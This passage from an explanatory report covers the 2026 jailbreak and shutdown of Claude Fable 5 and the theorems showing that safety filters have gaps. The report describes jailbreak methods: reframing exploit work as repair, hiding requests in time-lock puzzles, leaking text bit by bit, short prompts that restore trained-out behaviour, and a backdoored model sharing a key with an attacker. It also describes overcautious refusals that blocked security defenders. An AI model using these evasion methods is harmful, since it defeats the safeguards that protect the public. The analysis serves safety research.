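Downloadable models are the hardest part of the objection to answer. Davies's team found them about 15 times easier to break than models that companies keep on their own servers. A developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well for models that analyse proteins and removed the dangerous abilities selectively. However, the protection might not survive fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with a copy of the model can do, and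 the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

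## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown and the demand for a model that cannot be jailbroken

Claude Fable 5 was one of two models that held up in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published at the end of July 2026. Seven weeks earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model because of a jailbreak. The jailbreak was far from universal, and officials and security experts disagreed about whether it was a threat to the country or an ordinary request for help with code.

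### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released its new model on Tuesday 9 June in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive computer security. Fable 5 was the same model with much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. When its classifiers detected a risky request about computer security or biology, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

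Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about computer security, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all chatbots, but hadn't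 defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. Anthropic also said a review of the model's recent use had found no sign that anyone got genuinely dangerous material out of it.

Anthropic was using the word "jailbreak" unusually strictly, since most people would apply it when a chatbot gives an answer it has just refused to give. Its point about harm is more convincing, because a screenshot of a chatbot discussing explosives proves little until someone qualified has checked whether the answer would help anybody make them. The hidden instructions didn't matter much either, since Anthropic publishes them. However, outsiders couldn't check the company's review of its own logs.

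Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the jailbreak that led to the shutdown. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to warn him that people could jailbreak the new models. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

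The two sides describe Friday differently. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and wouldn't say what the threat was. Both accounts could be true if the officials pressed hard but gave few details.

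The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut the models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access too.

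### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic privately showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

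Anthropic gives a similar account but adds that the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. This may be the same code Moussouris described, because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop.

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same flaws. In its tests, weaker models did so, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that it asked to demonstrate the exploit could do it. Anthropic had already said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the flaws without any jailbreak.

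This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got only what an attacker could have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence that their technique was harmless. They tried it on flaws that weaker models could also find, so their results couldn't show what Fable 5 would have done with flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it doesn't describe a test on harder code.

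Anthropic's claim that the technique unblocked only routine defensive work is also a little generous. In a more detailed July account of its classifiers, the company listed exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable 5 should refuse, and said it blocks automatic exploit generation. Demonstrating an exploit for one known flaw may be harmless, but the filter probably should have stopped it under those rules.

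### The government's reasons

The Commerce Department's letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic. The government's reasons are therefore known mostly from unnamed officials and a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI.

Sacks wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls only after Amodei refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, but Amodei seems to have argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had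 moved to fix the problem or paused access.

The government's best argument concerned the capability of the model behind the filter. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. The administration wanted any model at that level to go through it before release, to make sure the government's own security was ready. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A model that can do serious harm may be more dangerous even with a strong filter than a less capable model with a weak one, which explains why the government might shut down a well-guarded model and leave poorly guarded ones alone.

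Officials were also worried about China. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. If so, the government had good reason to act before assessing the details. But Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign telecoms company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that access, though a source close to the company said it did so without being threatened.

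Officials also complained about procedure. On 2 June the president had issued an executive order setting up voluntary government oversight of powerful AI models. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials say that Anthropic failed to "honor" the order. The company released Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Anthropic said it had told the government about the release several times and had received explicit approval.

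One official also complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. This was true, and Anthropic had said so publicly at launch, but every company that runs a chatbot releases it knowing that it could be jailbroken.

Opinion did not split strictly along party lines. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and agreed with the administration. Another Democrat, Mark Warner, thought restricting exports of advanced AI might sometimes be justified, but only under clear and consistent rules. He questioned whether this decision had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between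 that dispute and the decision.

### A model that nobody can jailbreak

Later in June, Wired reported that the White House wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks before Fable 5 could return. Officials had told the company directly that this was a condition of release, according to Park's (2026) summary of the Wired article in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*.

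It's not clear how literally the demand for a model that cannot be jailbroken was meant. Sacks had asked only for a fix to one jailbreak. On 15 June Axios had described a jailbreak-proof model as one option, but said it might be impossible. A source told Axios that, if it was, Anthropic might just need to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

No company could have met the demand if it was taken literally. The UK AI Security Institute had found a way past every system it had tested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave later mentioned a jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that held up in FAR.AI's tests, to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said that applying such a standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company also could not have proved that it had complied, because no test can rule out every jailbreak.

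A supporter of the demand could accept all this and reply that nobody should release a model that needs a perfect filter, because such a filter can't be built. This position is coherent, and Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it unlocked dangerous scientific knowledge. But the position requires evidence that an ordinary leak from the model would be disastrous, and the Amazon report didn't provide any. It would also mean withholding the model from everyone who wanted it for other purposes, by Anthropic's count hundreds of millions of people.

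Moussouris objected that what the researchers had done wasn't a jailbreak, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. The prompts worked because they were requests for defensive work, so in her view Anthropic couldn't block them without making the model worse at defence. She had seen a similar problem with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" that were so broad that they accidentally covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. Moussouris was part of the American team that spent years negotiating exemptions.

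More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence about the models in general than about this jailbreak.

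The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. The signatories may have been right, since they used such models every day. But officials who thought Mythos was uniquely dangerous had reason to, given Anthropic's claim.

### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic had partly prepared for small jailbreaks by giving Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. The margin consists of harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks, so a jailbreak that gets just slightly past the classifier should reach only those.

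Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and every harmful request scores at least 60. If the company blocks scores of 60 and above, a trick that lowers scores by 20 points lets through harmful requests that would have scored between 60 and 80. If it blocks scores of 30 and above, the same trick lets through only requests that would have scored below 50, all of them harmless. A trick that lowers scores by 40 points would still let through some harmful requests.

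The margin helps much less against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look completely routine. If the score falls from 90 to 10, a threshold of 30 misses the request just as a threshold of 60 would. Anthropic relies on monitoring and other safeguards for such cases. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although it says this policy has hurt it with customers.

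In July Anthropic set out four categories of computer-security request. Fable 5 should always refuse prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. For now it should also refuse high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's systems to test them, because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who is asking. It should generally allow benign work such as debugging. Low-risk work falls between the high-risk and benign categories and includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most low-risk work but blocks a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained seems to fall into this category.

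The margin produces many false positives, which largely affect the people who defend computer systems. On launch day, security workers complained online that Fable 5 wouldn't do basic defensive tasks, and the open letter called its restrictions "a source of humor in the cyber community". Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a user usually gets a weaker answer rather than an outright refusal. But if the weaker model misses a flaw, the flaw stays in the software, where an attacker may find it. In July Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argued that bugs don't disappear when they're hidden from defenders.

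### The patch and the 99% figure

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. If so, an attacker would gain little from repeated attempts.

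The figure doesn't cover other techniques. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* reports that 11 other jailbreaks had worked on Fable 5 before the shutdown interrupted testing. 0DIN offers a tool for this kind of testing, so it benefits from finding jailbreaks. But its results also favoured Anthropic, because fewer jailbreaks had worked on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8 (91) or Opus 4.7 (130). Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts it measured or how much it varied the wording. The wording matters because minor changes had got Mindgard past OpenAI's patch that spring.

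The 99% figure also does not account for false positives. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no rate.

The patch probably did little for security. When Fable 5 blocks the technique, Opus 4.8 takes over, and Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws. The patch therefore barely hinders an attacker looking for those flaws, but it causes some false alarms for ordinary programmers. It would be more useful if the technique could also have uncovered harder flaws. Otherwise, its main benefit was helping to get Fable 5 back, much as school web filters were useful for reassuring parents and officials.

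Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has described the researchers' view fairly, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in June.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The government got a patch for one jailbreak and more say over future releases, but not a jailbreak-proof model. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

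### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Nobody had an agreed way to say how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. Software security has had one for years in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws so that companies know which to fix first. Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks in computer security, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

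- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools and other models can already do.
- **Breadth** measures how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** measures how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

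The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. A company can't lower the final level, but it can raise it if it thinks the formula understates the risk, for example because no quick fix exists.

The table applies the scale to two invented jailbreaks. One is a prompt, posted on a forum, that makes a model point out a famous flaw in old software. The other is a technique that a research team found after months of work and reported in confidence. It makes the model write expert-level attacks on many kinds of software, but only after many attempts.

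| Criterion | Forum prompt | Research team's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because ordinary scanners find the flaw | High |
| Breadth | None, because it works on a single flaw | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | Low |
| Discoverability | High | None |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably around the middle |

The forum prompt would get far more attention, but it would score lowest because it gives attackers nothing new. If someone leaked the team's technique, its discoverability would go from zero to the maximum and its level would probably rise, even though the model hadn't changed.

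Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

On this scale, the two sides' disagreement in June was about capability gain. By Anthropic's reasoning, the Amazon technique provided none, so it would score CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Officials who cared about what the model could do behind its filter would presumably have scored it higher. The scale can't resolve this disagreement unless both sides trust whoever does the scoring. Conveniently for Anthropic, its best argument was also on the criterion that can end the scoring.

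Another drawback of measuring capability gain against other models is that jailbreaks of the strongest models will score lower as weaker and less protected models improve, even if more people become able to carry out an attack. A company could then truthfully report that jailbreaks of its models were becoming less severe while the overall danger increased. The comparison still makes sense for deciding what to patch first, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little.

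### After the return

Anthropic invited researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that passes reports of security flaws to companies, and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying temporary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed how serious they were.

Pliny claimed in July to have a technique that worked on all models. FAR.AI's results that month neither support nor refute this, since its 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 may not have included anything like Pliny's. To test the claim, someone would have to run a similar trial of the technique on every model and have experts check the answers. Bruce Schneier, the critic of Australia's web filter, had written in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Fable 5's restriction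 on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but he did not discuss how much the bypass had unlocked.

A severity scale has since gained wider support. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, had proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. The system was still only a proposal, and a government that disagreed with an industry score could still order another shutdown.

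## The mathematical argument that a filter weaker than its model has gaps

In June 2026 the White House asked for a model that nobody could jailbreak. Eleven months earlier, six researchers had published a proof that a common safeguard, a small filter around a large model, can't guarantee this for every model. One of them was Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at Berkeley and MIT.

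*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses "filter" to mean a separate program that checks prompts or answers, such as a classifier. Its proof doesn't cover refusal training, which changes the model itself.

### The theorem

The model in the theorem is a powerful system that would answer at least some harmful requests if nothing stopped it. The filter checks each prompt first and passes it on or rejects it. Its makers can train it on the model's past answers, but it has no access to the model's weights or activations. It can also run far fewer computing steps on each prompt than the model can. It must accept nearly all innocent prompts, since a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless.

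Ball and colleagues proved that, for any large and varied supply of innocent prompts, there is a model for which someone can quickly write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. If the model can use about *t* steps, the theorem applies to filters that use far fewer than *t* to the power *c* steps, where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *c* were ½ and the model used a trillion steps, the theorem would apply to filters that use far fewer than a million. A filter that used a hundredth of the model's computation would have ten billion steps, so the theorem might not apply to it, even though it is much weaker than the model.

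### A message that takes too long to open

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. The cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the version used here in 1996. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. To open the puzzle, a computer squares *r*, divides by *n*, keeps the remainder, and repeats this *t* times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding computers doesn't speed it up.

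The creator knows *p* and *q*, which allows a shortcut. Squaring *r* *t* times raises it to the power 2ᵗ, and the creator can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Suppose *p* is 7, *q* is 11, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, so *n* is 77. Anyone else has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator works out that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and that 2⁴ is 16. In a real puzzle *n* has hundreds of digits and nobody else can find *p* and *q*. Opening the puzzle might take billions of squarings, while creating it takes a few thousand steps.

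An attacker can use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The result looks like random digits to any program that can't finish the squaring. A filter could reject random digits, so Ball and colleagues also hide them in ordinary text. A program that writes text chooses each word partly at random, and these digits can replace the random numbers it uses. The text reads normally, as a Toontown player's approved sentences did when they carried a code. The model recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

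To catch such a prompt, the filter would have to distinguish the disguised puzzle from truly random digits within its computing limit. The theorem follows from the cryptographic assumption that no program can do this within that limit.

### Some models, or all of them

The theorem shows that models with this weakness exist, but not that every model has it. The model in the proof is designed to look for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, and Ball and colleagues admit that it may behave in a "contrived" way. They reply that someone who builds a filter without being able to inspect the model can't rule out such behaviour. They also point out that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016 a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to take more than $60 million from a system built on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. This is a fair warning, but it is little evidence of how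 often such flaws matter in practice.

The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem. The article reports that a later paper, inspired by the proof, found a gap of this kind in several deployed chatbots.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the proof, adds some small experiments with two small filters, one from Meta and one from Google. Meta's filter let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, and Google's let through 79%. When the prompts were disguised with simple encodings, Meta's filter let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding, and Google's between 78% and 92%. These filters had only 8 billion and 2 billion weights, respectively, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger systems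 around Claude or ChatGPT. They do show that a simple disguise can be enough to get past a weak filter, without advanced cryptography.

### Testing the premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The filter is separate from the model and has no access to its internal workings.
2. The filter has much less computing power than the model.
3. The model will do the hidden work and answer the request it finds.
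4. The cryptographic assumptions hold.

If one of these is false, the proof doesn't apply, though the filter may still have gaps for other reasons.

Probes break the premise that the filter is separate from the model, because they use the model's own activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters ignore a rich source of evidence by checking only text. If a harmful request shows up in the activations once the model has decoded it, a small probe might catch what a separate filter of the same size would miss, though no theorem guarantees this. Probes also fit the researchers' own conclusion that filters need access to the model's internals.

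A company could use a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues set this option aside because anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to ask who checks the filter. This reasoning makes sense for a regulator that doesn't trust the model, but it is less convincing for a company that uses a second copy of its own model as a checker, because an attacker would then have to fool both copies. The main obstacle is the added computation, which could roughly double the total if the second copy checked every exchange.

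Companies reduce the cost by sending the stronger check only the exchanges that a cheaper first check flags as suspicious. This helps against ordinary jailbreaks, but not against the prompts in the proof, because the first check doesn't flag them. A company could also send a random 1% of all exchanges to the stronger check, but this would catch only about 1% of the hidden requests.

The 2025 paper also proves that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter can detect their messages in a practical amount of time, even one more powerful than the model. The model would have to cooperate with the attacker, for example because somebody sabotaged its training, so this is a much less likely threat to an ordinary chatbot.

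In the proof, the rigged model responds to a hidden request almost exactly as the original model would have responded to an open one. If the original model would refuse the open request, hiding it doesn't help the attacker. A model that decodes a request and then refuses it therefore defeats the attack, which is probably the best reply to the theorem for chatbots with good refusal training. But Wei and colleagues described gaps in refusal training that may lead a model to answer a decoded request it would have refused in plain English.

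A real chatbot also isn't built to look for puzzles in ordinary sentences. An attacker would normally have to ask it to decode the disguised text, which gives a filter something to detect. Refusing unreadable input would stop many attempts, but it would also wrongly block some legitimate requests from programmers and students of cryptography. Long calculations usually appear in a chatbot's written reasoning or in code it runs, and the company can check both.

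Another option is to rewrite every prompt before the model receives it, to try to destroy any hidden message. Ball and colleagues link this defense to watermarking, which hides a mark in a model's text to show where it came from. A hidden request can survive any edits that a watermark can survive. Nobody has a watermark that survives every edit, so heavy rewriting might work, but it could also change what an innocent user was asking.

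**Cryptography.** Nobody has proved that there is no faster method than repeated squaring, although decades of experience suggest there isn't one. A large quantum computer could factor *n* and solve the puzzle quickly. But cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles that should resist quantum computers, so the cryptographic premise is probably the safest of the four.

### Checking the answer instead

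The theorem about prompts hides only the request. The model's reply is in plain language, so an output check could still recognise it.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output checks, in which a rigged model locks harmful content in a puzzle inside an innocent-looking answer. No efficient filter can detect the content, even one that runs longer than the model. The recipient might spend days solving the puzzle, while a filter has to decide in the short time a user will wait for a reply.

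This theorem applies only when harm is hard to judge. The researchers concede that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to judge, and their example of a hard case is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the proof has to keep the judge of harm separate from the filter, because a program that could judge harm would itself be a filter. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognise than a discriminatory business plan, so the theorem applies least to some of the answers that companies most want to block.

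### Codes, programs and permitted parts

Two years before the time-lock proof, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave three arguments that filters based on meaning can't be fully reliable. The arguments apply in different circumstances.

One argument concerns computer programs. In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation finishes. To decide whether the program is harmful, a filter must decide whether the calculation will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this in every case. A filter therefore can't correctly classify every program that a chatbot might write.

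Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Amer, Kinczel and Long worked out the limit more exactly in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026). If a model can produce every possible text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists only when some procedure can decide which texts are forbidden. But every real chatbot has a maximum output length, so for a fixed rule about which texts are forbidden, its forbidden answers form a finite list. A program that checks this list would be a perfect filter.

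Although that perfect filter can exist, it may be impossible to build in practice. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of only 100 characters, so nobody could write out the list. A jailbreak can also exist without anyone being able to find it.

Amer and colleagues also describe a case where perfect enforcement is more realistic. A filter that checks a program's text can't always predict whether the program will delete a file, but software that controls every action the program takes can block the deletion when the program attempts it. This works for chatbots that act through other software, provided the company can list the harmful actions and block each one. It doesn't help when the harm comes from what a person learns from the chatbot's answer.

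Glukhov and colleagues' argument about codes holds even for texts of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others. A user and a chatbot could use a code in which a permitted answer stands for a forbidden one. If the filter must also forbid coded versions of forbidden answers, it has to forbid that permitted answer too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter must allow everything or nothing. A procedure that examines only the answer cannot determine what it means under every possible code.

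The proof is valid but sets a very strict standard. By that standard, a weather forecast would be forbidden, because two people could have agreed that "rain" stands for something terrible. The proof also assumes that the model can apply any code it is given and that the filter checks only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say the result doesn't cover a filter that also checks the request, in which the user may have had to explain the code. Anthropic's newer classifier checks the request and the answer together.

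Their last argument needs no code. It concerns users who collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and put them together themselves, which OpenAI also worries about. Many malicious programs, for instance, consist of functions that each have ordinary uses, so a filter that judges each answer correctly would still permit every piece.

Asking for forbidden content in pieces works only for someone who already knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. For example, the letters of the alphabet can be arranged into any forbidden document, but only a user who already has the document would know the right order. The method is more concerning when the pieces are hard to make and easy to combine.

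Even a system that permits only two answers could leak a forbidden text one binary digit at a time, as a two-sentence menu could have done in Toontown. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 requests. The model would have to work out the forbidden text correctly each time, and an account that sent that many requests would be easy to notice.

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that companies should treat filtering as a security problem and use measures such as monitoring users and limiting who has access to what. They left out methods that examine a model's internals because such methods can make errors and offer no clear guarantee (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). Probes, which are one such method, are therefore imperfect, but companies can still use them to reduce misses.

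### Behaviour that a prompt can bring back

The time-lock theorem would not apply to a model that declines harmful requests after decoding them. However, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can bring back any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible, so refusal training may not make a model decline every time.

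They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The badly behaved part starts with a small share, α. Each sentence of a prompt written in its style is evidence that the conversation belongs to it, so the model becomes more likely to continue in the same way. The number of sentences that is certain to be enough is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how strongly each sentence favours the badly behaved part, and ε is how close the model must come to behaving as badly as that part. The logarithms are natural ones.

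Suppose β is 5, at the low end of the values that Wolf and colleagues consider plausible for Meta's Llama models, and ε is 0.01. If the badly behaved part starts with a share of one in a million, about four sentences from the attacker are enough. If its share is a million times smaller, the number rises only to about seven.

The theorem also covers a company that generates several answers and sends the best-behaved one. If the company chooses from 100 answers, the attacker needs to add only about one sentence to the prompt. Making the model misbehave is somewhat harder in a conversation, because each well-behaved reply counts as evidence for the model's well-behaved part.

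Wolf and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to behave well, using traits such as agreeableness. About three sentences were enough to bring out the bad behaviour, as their theory predicted. They couldn't extract the badly behaved part from the model, so they trained a separate copy to behave badly and used sentences it generated. An outsider can train such a copy of a downloadable model, but not of ChatGPT or Claude.

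The theorem applies only if the bad behaviour survives as a distinct part of the model that stays bad whatever the prompt. If training removed the behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem wouldn't apply. It also concerns general tendencies, such as rudeness, and a prompt can't bring out knowledge that the model never had. Finally, it covers only the model, not a separate classifier that checks prompts. A prompt full of hostile sentences might make the model misbehave, but a classifier would have a good chance of catching it. To get past both the model's training and the classifier, an attacker would need a prompt that changes the model's behaviour and still looks innocent.

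In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested models and filters together. Giving the filters more computation reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model. Dutt et al. identified harm largely by keywords, so this result is weak evidence that real harm would persist.

### Whether a gap exists and what it costs to find

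A proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show that a person can find one with reasonable effort. The theorems differ in how much they establish about whether jailbreaks exist and how hard they are to find.

| Argument | Does a gap exist? | What does it cost to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues on prompts | Yes, for some specially built models | Little for those models; unknown for real chatbots |
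| Ball and colleagues on answers | Yes, for some rigged models and hard-to-judge harms | Unknown for real chatbots |
| Glukhov and colleagues on programs | Yes, for an idealised system without limits on length or memory | Not covered |
| Glukhov and colleagues on codes | Yes, if the model can apply any code and the filter checks only the answer | Not covered |
| Glukhov and colleagues on permitted parts | Yes, if the parts are permitted and the user can combine them | Depends on what the user already knows |
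| Wolf and colleagues | Yes, if the bad behaviour survives as a distinct part of the model | Limits the prompt's length, but not the work of finding it |

Wolf and colleagues come closest to showing how much effort an attack on a real model takes, because they show that a short prompt is enough. But a short prompt can still be hard to find, since a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ prompts of 20 words, too many to try. Attackers succeed because they have better methods than guessing, and none of these theorems measures how well those methods work against a particular chatbot.

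Even a filter with a low average error can be exploited. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter could misjudge infinitely many texts and still almost never make a mistake in ordinary use, because people may never write those texts. An attacker, however, looks for them deliberately. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, who gets past the filter one time in a hundred and then causes $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 per use, however well the filter works for everyone else.

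A company can reduce that figure by making attacks rarer, less successful or less harmful, and none of the theorems rules this out. But the theorems don't guarantee any minimum cost for an attacker. Cryptographers can often show that breaking a code would be at least as hard as solving a well-known mathematical problem. Nobody has a comparable result for jailbreaking a chatbot, so estimates such as FAR.AI's $14,000 have to come from testing.
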